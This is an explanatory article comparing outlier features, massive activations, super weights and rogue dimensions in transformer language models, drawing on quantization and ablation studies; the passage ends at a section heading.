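# Outlier features, massive activations, super weights and rogue dimensions in transformers: which are the same thing?

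## The numbers inside a transformer and the four kinds that stand out

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer until it can predict a word. Most of the numbers stay small, but a few grow enormous, and a few others affect the model far more than their size would suggest. Since 2021, researchers have found such exceptions several times, often while working on other problems, and have given them different names.

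*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) tests whether standard measures of word similarity work inside transformers, and finds that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominate the result. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes "outlier features" that interfered with running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes single values thousands of times larger than their neighbours. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies individual parameters whose removal leaves a model unable to write a sentence.

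Many authors write as though these four kinds were one phenomenon. Dettmers and colleagues listed Timkey and van Schijndel among earlier work on outlier features. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a single history from Timkey and van Schijndel through outlier features to massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) credits Dettmers and colleagues with identifying massive activations first. In a paragraph about rogue dimensions, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) calls massive activations "the same phenomenon" as the outlier dimensions of BERT, an older and smaller model. The introduction to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also brings in super weights, citing Yu and colleagues for the harm that follows from removing massive activations.

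Other authors distinguish massive activations from outlier features. The 2024 paper on massive activations has a section arguing that the two differ, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as "distinct from conventional channel-wise outlier features". Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, list four differences between massive activations and the outlier dimensions they found in final layers, which are a fifth kind. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, put outlier features and massive activations in one lineage, but explain in an appendix why the largest activation in a model is not a test for outlier features.

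Some of this is loose wording and some of it is real uncertainty about what the measurements imply. Telling the two apart takes some acquaintance with the inside of the model. (Two of the teams have a first author named Sun: Mingjie Sun in 2024 and Shangwen Sun in 2026.)

### The hidden state and the residual stream

Partway through processing a text, a model's hidden state is a grid of numbers with one row for each token and one column for each channel. Papers also call a channel a dimension or a feature. The versions of GPT-2 and BERT that Timkey and van Schijndel studied have 768 channels, and the newer models that Macocco and colleagues studied have between 3,584 and 5,120. Channels are numbered separately in each model, so channel 1415 in one model has no relation to channel 1415 in another.

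Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks. A block does not replace the grid. It computes a correction of the same shape and adds it:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(Hᵢ))

Hᵢ is the grid that enters block i, Fᵢ is the block's computation, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step that the next part explains. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

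Hᵢ₊₁ = H₁ + F₁(…) + F₂(…) + … + Fᵢ(…)

The grid at any depth is therefore the initial list for each token plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and nothing in it decays. If an early block adds 2,000 to one cell and the following blocks each add or subtract a few units, the cell stays near 2,000 until some later block adds about −2,000. The same huge value in thirty consecutive layers may therefore come from a single block's addition.

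The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each row: a query, a key and a value. It then scores how well one token's query matches another token's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token receives the weighted average of the values. A model runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can draw only on itself.

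An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with little content is a fairly harmless place. Sinks are a pattern in the attention weights, not in the hidden state, so they are not one of the four kinds here. However, they repeatedly appear alongside massive activations, often at the same tokens.

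The feed-forward block treats each row separately. In Llama-type models its computation on a token's vector h is

F(h) = D ( SiLU(G h) ⊙ U h )

The matrices G and U each expand the vector to three or four times its width. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry. The last matrix, D, is the down-projection. It takes the product, call it a, back to the width of the stream, and channel k of the result is

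Dₖ₁a₁ + Dₖ₂a₂ + Dₖ₃a₃ + …

A single entry Dₖᵢ carries the intermediate value aᵢ into channel k only. Yu and colleagues point out that if Dₖᵢ and aᵢ are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. One parameter among billions can therefore be largely responsible for one enormous number.

### The stream and its normalized copy

Blocks in most current models do not read the stream as it stands. They read a copy in which every token's vector has a standard size:

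RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and multiply each channel by a learned scale. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the vector's mean first.

Normalization makes an extreme value much smaller and nearly erases the rest of what the token carried. Suppose a model has 4,096 channels, so that √d is 64, and a token has 2,000 in one channel and 0.2 in all the others, roughly the contrast that Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in LLaMA2-7B. The length of this vector is almost exactly 2,000. In the normalized copy, before the learned scale, the large entry becomes 64 and each of the others becomes about 0.006. In an ordinary token, with 0.2 in every channel, each entry would become 1. No entry in the copy can exceed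 √d before the learned scale, however large it is in the stream.

The learned scale also makes a channel's size in the normalized copy partly arbitrary. Multiplying one channel's scale by ten and dividing the matching weights of the next matrix by ten makes that channel ten times larger in the copy, but the model still computes the same function. Shangwen Sun and colleagues use this freedom to leave the scale out of their formula. SmoothQuant, a compression method, uses the same kind of freedom to shift awkwardly large values out of the activations and into the weights.

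This matters because studies measured at different points. When two teams disagree about which channels are extreme, the first thing to check is where each of them measured. Dettmers and colleagues looked for outlier features at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrices, which in models with this layout are mostly normalized copies of the residual stream. Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured the stream itself after each addition and left out everything inside the blocks. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recorded both the layer outputs and the inputs to the down-projection in LLaMA2-7B. In the layer outputs, extreme values persisted from shallow layers through the middle ones, while at the down-projection they appeared only in a few shallow and deep layers. Chen and colleagues collected values at six kinds of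 point in 24 recent open models and found the largest one in the residual stream in 22 of them.

BERT uses an older layout that normalizes after each addition, so the next grid is LayerNorm(H + F(H)). Because this rescales the stream itself at every step, an early spike cannot pass through the network unchanged as it can in Llama. This difference affects comparisons between BERT and later models.

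### Measures and interventions

Quantization means storing or multiplying a model's numbers with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme, absmax, multiplies every number in a grid by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds to whole numbers. If the largest value is 2, an entry of 0.2 becomes 13, which converts back to roughly 0.2. If the largest value is 2,000, every entry between about −8 and 8 becomes zero. This is why people who compress models were among the first to care about outliers.

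Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next word. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely words.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity is a sum over channels, so Timkey and van Schijndel could split the similarity into one contribution per channel. A layer's anisotropy is the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. It is zero if the tokens' vectors point evenly in all directions and close to one if they all lie in a narrow cone.

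Ablation means setting a weight, a value or a whole channel to zero, or to its average, and checking how the model's behavior changes. Setting a number to zero removes it altogether, whereas setting it to its average removes only its variation from one input to the next. If a model fails with the number at zero but still works with it at its average, the model uses that number as a constant.

### Four types of object

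With the grid in view, the four kinds turn out to differ in type before any question of size arises.

An outlier feature is a column of the hidden state, which is a channel, with large values at many tokens and in many layers. A massive activation is a single cell, at a particular token and channel, and the rest of its column may be ordinary. A super weight is a single entry in a down-projection matrix rather than the hidden state. It is the same for every text, whereas a cell of the hidden state exists only while the model is processing a text. A rogue dimension is a column of the hidden state, like an outlier feature, but it is identified by its share of a similarity score computed from pairs of tokens.

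Authors do not always keep to these types. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces massive activations as a small number of channels with very large magnitudes. This wording describes a column instead of a cell, which makes the distinction from outlier features hard to state. The mistake is easy to make because massive activations do occur in a few fixed channels.

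The four are not all literally the same, because a column, a cell and a parameter are different objects. But a cell lies in a column, and a parameter can write to it, so the names may still belong to one mechanism. An and colleagues distinguish activation, weight and attention outliers, and argue that the weight outliers produce the activation outliers, which in turn cause the attention outliers. The useful question about any two of the kinds is whether they share a location, a cause or a function.

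Two kinds share a location if they occupy the same channel of the same model and, where applicable, the same tokens and layers. A super weight's channel is the one that its row of the down-projection writes to. In Llama 2 7B, for example, Yu and colleagues' super weight is in row 2533, and channel 2533 is one of the two where Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations. A model has thousands of channels, so two unrelated sets of a few channels each would rarely overlap by chance, and a match is evidence of a connection.

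It is not proof of identity, and a channel that is extreme by one definition can fall far short of another. For example, a channel might be enormous at the first token of every sequence and ordinary elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel drew random pairs of tokens from sequences of 128. Both tokens would be first tokens about once in 16,000 draws, so this channel would add almost nothing to the average similarity, even though it holds the largest number in the grid.

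**Cause.** One kind may produce another, or both may come from a common source. The cause can mean the block or weight that produces an extreme value when the model runs, or the reason the model learned to produce such values during training. Researchers can test the first by removing the suspected block or weight. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight of Llama-7B, the massive activation in its channel shrank by 75%. Researchers can test the second by training models with a different design or optimizer and seeing which outliers fail to appear. If one training change removes two kinds together, that suggests a common origin, though the change could also have removed two separate causes.

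**Function.** A number's function is what the model uses it for, and the main tool for studying it is ablation. Damage alone is weak evidence that two things share a function. Zeroing outlier features and zeroing massive activations both ruin perplexity, but parts with different functions can both be essential. A better comparison looks at how the predictions go wrong, and at whether restoring one thing makes up for the loss of the other. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and restored the massive activation by hand, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That pair passes the test of location and mostly passes the test of cause, but more than half of the weight's effect on accuracy must run through something other than the activation.

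## Outlier features: channels that are large at most tokens

Dettmers and colleagues found outlier features while trying to fit large models onto cheaper hardware. In models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, the attention projections and feed-forward matrices hold about 95% of the parameters, so storing each of these in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the memory a model needs. Existing 8-bit methods performed worse as models grew, and the team traced most of the drop in performance to a few channels.

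### Why a large column defeats 8-bit arithmetic

In a blog post about the paper, its first author, Dettmers, gave the example of a token's row with ten values. Nine lie between −2.11 and 0.34, and the tenth is −67.

Absmax quantization maps 67 to 127, so neighbouring levels are 67/127, or about 0.53, apart. Rounding and converting back turns 0.08, −0.10 and −0.23 into zero, and −0.28, −0.29 and −0.38 into −0.53. The ten numbers occupy only five of the 255 available levels, and the average error is 0.12. Without the −67, the levels would be 0.017 apart, and every remaining entry would change by less than 0.01.

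Giving each token its own scale does not prevent this loss of precision when a whole column is large, because every row then contains its own large value, such as −60 or −67. The row above already had its own scale. Per-token scales do help with massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens, because only those tokens' rows lose precision.

Giving each channel its own scale would isolate the column, but matrix multiplication gets in the way. Each output is a sum over channels:

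Yₛₒ = Σₕ Xₛₕ Wₕₒ

Here s indexes the token, h the channel and o the output. If each row of X has a scale cₛ and each column of W has a scale dₒ, both scales factor out of the sum. The hardware can then add up products of 8-bit integers and multiply by cₛdₒ once at the end. A scale that depends on h can't be factored out, so every product would need its own correction. SmoothQuant avoids this by moving the channel's scale into the weights beforehand.

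In the paper's measurements, a 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision. In 8 bits, its perplexity rose to 19.08 with a single absmax scale for each matrix and to 16.49 with a scale for each row, both worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's. Model size does not fully explain the loss, because the single scale also raised the smallest model's perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76. Row scales brought that down to 30.93.

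### The definition and its thresholds

Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude was at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions.

They arrived at all three numbers by trial. They chose 6 because compression no longer worsened perplexity once they handled every channel with values that large in higher precision. They chose the other two thresholds so that only one outlier would remain in their smallest model, which they say has 125 million parameters. The next most common outlier in that model appeared in a single layer. Small models therefore have few outlier features partly because of how the thresholds were chosen. In their detailed results, however, the model with one outlier feature is the smallest GPT-2, listed at 117 million parameters, and it sits exactly on both thresholds. A 125-million-parameter model from Meta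 has two outlier features.

The thresholds apply to the inputs of the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix, which are mostly normalized copies of the residual stream. The team excluded the attention computation and the down-projection, where they reported no such outliers. LayerNorm gives each token's entries a standard deviation of 1 before applying the learned scale, so a value of 6 at that point is six standard deviations from the mean. Chen and colleagues therefore call the criterion a "6σ rule", but the learned scale can change whether a channel meets it even when the residual stream stays the same.

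### What happened as models grew

The survey covered ten models: four sizes of GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The table lists them from worst to best perplexity. The last column is the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median value |
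|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
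| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The best-known result is that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumps from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. These percentages are from the paper's text and differ slightly from the tabulated figures for GPT-J. At 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. The outliers also grow abruptly in size at this point. Dettmers' blog post gives a size of about 95 for OPT-66B, another Meta model, so the growth slows later.

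The share of affected layers barely differs between the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model and GPT-J, which is more than four times larger, but it reaches 100% in a model with only 12% more parameters than GPT-J. When the share is plotted against perplexity instead of size, the flat stretch between the first two models shrinks because they are only 2.1 points apart, while the earlier climb from 25% to 64% spreads over more than 17 points. Dettmers and colleagues described this second curve as a smooth exponential and concluded that nothing sudden happens. Their explanation is that perplexity also reflects the amount and quality of training data, so it tracks what a model has learned better than size does. The number of outlier features never falls as perplexity improves, but it falls once as size increases, from four in the 1.3-billion Fairseq model to two in the 1.5-billion GPT-2.

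Smooth growth describes the number of outlier features better than their spread across layers. The share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100% within half a point of perplexity, but the two models come from different developers and differ in code and training data. Within the Fairseq series, the share goes from 64% to 52% to 100%. Ten models are too few to separate the effect of scale from that of the training recipe, and Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) have since found that training choices such as weight decay can suppress such outliers.

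All six outlier channels in the 6.7-billion-parameter model each keep one sign, as do six of the seven in the 13-billion-parameter model. Absmax quantization therefore leaves nearly half its levels unused. Zeropoint quantization, which shifts the range to fit the data, lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 19.08 to 13.94.

### Zeroing the channels

Dettmers and colleagues set these channels to zero to test whether the models depend on them. When they did this at the input to the attention projections, one layer at a time so that errors could not build up, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. When they let the altered values pass through the whole network, perplexity rose by 600–1000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed seven random channels instead.

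The control shows that removing seven arbitrary channels does not break the model. But the control channels are not matched to the outliers for size, and removing numbers around −40 changes a matrix product far more than removing numbers around 0.3. A channel that is large and negative at most tokens is also close to a constant. Setting the outlier channels to their averages would have shown whether the models need only that constant, but the paper does not include that test.

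In the blog post, which he called more speculative than the paper, Dettmers proposed a use for such a constant. If a channel always holds about −60, a later matrix can multiply it by a positive weight and push a chosen output far below zero, where the next non-linear function erases it. The model could then use the channel to remove unwanted features, and it would help if every layer used the same channel for this.

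### A separate path for a few channels

The remedy, LLM.int8(), splits the matrix product in two:

XW ≈ Σ (outlier channels, in 16 bits) + Σ (all other channels, in 8 bits)

The first sum covers every channel with a value above 6 in the current input, and the matching rows of W. The second uses a separate scale for each row of X and each column of W. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the first sum never includes more than seven channels, so over 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits. The 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity returned to 12.45, the same as at full precision. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, ran on three 80-gigabyte processors instead of eight, at about the same speed.

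The rule for choosing channels here is looser than the definition of an outlier feature. One value above 6 at one token is enough, with no requirement about layers or positions. The method therefore also uses 16-bit precision for any channel with a massive activation that is still large after normalization, so its success is weak evidence about which of the two kinds caused the damage.

### Large columns in current models

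Later work on 4-bit formats has measured outlier channels again. *OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the channels of Qwen3-8B into groups of 16, 32 or 64 and examined tokens where a group's largest value exceeded five times the layer's mean magnitude. The channel that most often held a group's largest value did so in 60–80% of these cases at the attention inputs, 60–70% at the first feed-forward matrices, 40–50% at the output projection and 20–35% at the down-projection. If the largest value fell on a random channel each time, the figure for groups of 32 would be little more than 3%.

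So large values still occur in fixed channels, and the pattern is strongest at inputs that Dettmers and colleagues had singled out. Zhang and colleagues confirmed it in Llama3-8B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes similar ridges through the layers of Qwen2.5 and also finds outliers in a model with linear attention. But the new measure is broader than the old one. It picks out one channel per group, so in a model with 4,096 channels and groups of 32 it could pick out 128 channels, compared with six or seven in 2022.

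The size threshold has held up less well. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OCGQuant*, worked with NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 neighbouring values share a scale. An outlier channel therefore reduces the precision of only the 15 values that share its scale, so they reordered the channels to place ones with small values around each outlier. Reordering alone improved the perplexity of the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B from 19.25 to 17.18, against 16.67 at 16 bits. In Llama3.2-3B it made almost no difference (8.62 and 8.63). A model with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters can therefore have outlier channels that matter, and a larger one from another family may gain little from reordering.

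These teams disagree more about where large columns come from than about whether they exist. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, used their own test, which counts a channel as an outlier if its mean exceeds the grid's average by four standard deviations and its values vary little between tokens. In the LLaMA and GPT-2 models they examined, the number of such channels rose sharply at the first normalization, before any block had added its output to the residual stream. The increase came from the normalization's learned scale, since the preceding division by the token's standard deviation added no outlier channels. When Raman and colleagues replaced the most extreme entries of that scale with its average, many outlier channels disappeared, but the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 7.83 to 11.42. Replacing the same number of random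 entries raised it only to 7.91. Because they did not adjust the next matrix to compensate, this shows that the model needs those channels at roughly their trained strength, but it does not show that the large values themselves are necessary.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that a few fixed channels of the residual stream were large at almost every token in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They named these channels residual sinks and identified them with the outliers of 2022. But in a 24.6-billion-parameter model that they trained, normalization's learned scale for the sink channel was as low as 0.004, while most other channels had scales near 1. In a model with 4,096 channels, a normalized channel can reach at most 64 before scaling, so a scale of 0.004 would leave at most about 0.26 at the block's input. The channel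 would then fail the 2022 test despite being very large in the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues think it serves to lengthen the vector so that normalization shrinks the other channels.

The term "outlier feature" may therefore cover both channels that are large in the residual stream and channels that the learned scale makes large. Neither team tested for both in the same model. The learned scale cannot be the only source of outliers, because Qiu and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2024) in which outliers persisted without it.

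A residual sink can share a channel with a massive activation, but it can evidently also exist without one. In Qwen3-235B, channel 1423 is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first one. In Qwen3-Next, channel 1572 stands out at every token, although nothing in the residual stream exceeds 38.5 and Qiu and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in that model.

Current models differ greatly in how much they depend on their largest channel. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, removed one channel from each of two models with nearly the same architecture and tested them on a small set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 83% to 79%. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, dropped from 83% to zero, and the model repeated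 a single word. LLaDA has one channel that is extreme at all positions through the first half of its layers. In Llama, the five largest channels are similar in size and a different one is largest in almost every layer, which differs from the picture in which all layers share the same outlier channels. The small loss in Llama does not contradict the 2022 ablation, which was a harsher test because it removed up to seven channels at once.

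### How large activations get

A model's largest activation gives another check on the claim that scale drives outliers, though it is not a test for outlier features. Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 texts through 27 released models and found maxima from 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Within a family, the maximum usually rises with size, from 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B. Across families and generations, size predicts the maximum poorly. Qwen3-1.7B exceeds 14,000, more than Qwen2.5-7B, while the Qwen3.5 models all range from the hundreds to the low thousands. Mixture-of-experts models had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size, but this comparison includes only two pairs.

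Other measurements agree only in part. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also reports about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30–40 for Llama-3-8B. Yao and colleagues found values in the hundreds in Llama3.1-8B, and Raman and colleagues found values of about 300 at the first token in that model, which a sample of later tokens would miss. Results for GPT-OSS conflict more sharply. Qiu and colleagues saw no massive activations in it after averaging over layers, but Chen and colleagues measured 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version and counted it among the models that have them.

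Chen and colleagues also quantized one layer in each of eight models to 8 bits, choosing the layer with the highest peak. With absmax scaling, Qwen3.5-0.8B had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.1 decibels, so the error had about 1/800 of the signal's power. Most models with medium or high peaks had ratios of 10 to 14 decibels, where the error has between 1/10 and 1/25 of the signal's power. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had much lower ratios than Qwen3.5-0.8B despite their fairly low peaks, so the spread of the remaining values matters too.

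## Massive activations: a few huge values at particular tokens

The outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described are large at many tokens. Two years later, Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported values that are far larger but occur at only a few tokens in a text, often just one or two.

The main example was LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 channels. In one of its hidden states, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. The next three were 1,547, 802 and 477, while the fifth largest was only 157 and the tenth was 46. The four massive values all occur in channels 1415 and 2533, two at the first token and two at the first period or newline. A text with no period or newline has only the two at the first token.

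The same team found a similar pattern in LLaMA2-13B and in Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, though at different tokens.

| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| Second | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| Third | 802 | 51 | 1,015 |
| Fifth | 157 | 47 | 303 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Channels | 1415, 2533 | 2100, 4743 | 2070, 3398 |
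| Tokens | first token; first period or newline | first token | first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state, and calls this definition loose. The exact threshold hardly matters in LLaMA2-13B, where no value lies between 51 and 781. In LLaMA2-7B, the fifth-largest value is 785 times the median, so whether it qualifies depends on how loosely "about 1,000" is read. The paper counts only the top four.

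GPT-2 and MPT resemble LLaMA2-13B, with massive activations at the first token only. Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B resemble Mixtral, and in LLaMA2-70B the affected tokens include digits in some dates. Massive activations tend to occur at tokens like these, which carry little meaning. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also reports them at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. The channels are more regular than the tokens. In every model that either team examined, massive activations occurred in very few channels, and those channels stayed the same from text to text.

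### Constants that some models cannot lose

Massive activations vary little from one input sequence to another, relative to their size. Across 100 sequences, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations were only about 1% of the averages.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues then tested what the models use these values for. They ran each model up to the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B), overwrote only those activations, and ran the remaining layers.

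Setting the massive activations to zero broke both models. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, went from 5.47 to infinity in the 7B model and from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from about 70% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages instead left WikiText perplexity at 5.47 and 4.88, and raised perplexity on two other collections of text by at most 0.02.

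The second result is more informative about function than the first because it shows that these models need the value to be present but not to vary. Such a value works like the bias b in a linear layer y = Wx + b, which is the same for every input x. Because the test kept the values at their original tokens, it cannot show whether the choice of token carries information.

Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions in 17 models and got a more mixed picture. The table gives WikiText perplexity for ten of them.

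| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
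| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

In eight of the 17 models, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity by no more than about 11%, so they are not essential in every model. Replacing them with their average was harmless in these eight models, but this is not evidence that they act as a bias, since setting them to zero was nearly harmless too.

It is unclear why some models tolerate losing these values and others do not. Whether the feed-forward blocks are gated does not fully explain it. Falcon-7B has the older, ungated blocks and its perplexity rose tenfold, while Phi-4 has gated blocks and was barely affected. Most of the tolerant models with ungated blocks are small or early, but size does not explain the difference either, since Gemma 3 tolerated the loss at 1 and 12 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. The best indicator that Owen and colleagues found, which they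 call weak, is how the size of the values changes across layers. Models in which the values appear abruptly, stay flat and vanish abruptly tend to degrade most.

That pattern may result from the test itself, which removes the values only at the layer where they first appear. In OPT and Phi-2 they build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps, so later layers may restore much of what was removed. Zeroing the values at every layer would be a fairer test of these models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, from two models with ungated blocks. Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare cut its accuracy from 63% to 26%, and zeroing six in Pythia-160M halved its accuracy. Zeroing random activations made almost no difference.

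Owen and colleagues also tested models with and without the start-of-text marker that many models receive in training. Without it, Gemma-7B had no massive activations and its perplexity rose from 6.40 to 311 million. The missing activations may not have caused this rise, though it resembles the effect of zeroing them, because leaving out the marker also gives the model an input unlike those in its training.

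### One early layer writes the value and a late one cancels it

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked the largest values through seven Llama and Qwen models, separately measuring the residual stream, which is a running sum, and what each block adds to it. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks, which is the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the massive activations into the residual stream. The next 57 blocks barely change them, because what these blocks add to the same channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the sum to the normal range.

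In the other models, the values also rise, plateau and fall, sometimes with more blocks involved. In Qwen3-8B, block 14 of 72 writes the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. Qwen2.5-14B uses one block to write them and four to cancel them.

The cancellation matters because the model normalizes the stream once more before it predicts the next word. Without the cancellation, the massive activations would dominate the normalized values at that token, and the model would make almost the same prediction after any first word.

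Some models don't follow this pattern. In Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models, the values keep growing through the layers, which Owen and colleagues tentatively link to the extra normalization these models apply after each block. Gemma-7B has a spike in its last layer. Shi and colleagues saw massive activations return at the first token in the last two layers of the models they studied, but they don't explain why.

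Shi and colleagues call the layer where the values appear the Massive Emergence Layer. In the ten models where they located it, it was always between layers 2 and 7. Their results mostly agree with other measurements. They put it at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, which is where block 14 belongs, and at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where they put it at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the chat version, but Mao and colleagues found the spike at layer 2 in a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning rarely moves massive activations, so the results probably differ because the two groups measured different things. Shi and colleagues tracked the length of a token's whole vector, and Mao and colleagues looked for single outputs above 100.

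The spike develops in two steps inside the layer. In Qwen3-4B, the normalization before the feed-forward block gives the first token a larger output than other tokens, because more of that token's content lies in channels with a large learned scale. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalization, the massive activation was much smaller but still appeared. When they removed the feed-forward block, a spike still emerged in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. So the layer is the main source of a lasting spike, but other parts of the model can evidently start one.

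Mao and colleagues traced the trigger for massive activations to the value of a single channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token enters the feed-forward block of layer 2 with a value of 8.8 in channel 894, while its other channels are all below 2 in absolute value. In one example, the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none of them spiked. To isolate the channel's effect, the team fed the block random vectors with the largest entry swapped into channel 894, and the output contained values of up to about 400. Swapping the largest entry into channel 0 or 1742 instead produced no spike. They found a corresponding channel in five other models with up to 32 billion parameters, though in some of them the trigger is a strongly negative value. A few unusual columns of the down-projection turn this moderate input into a very large output.

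### Why almost any token spikes when it comes first

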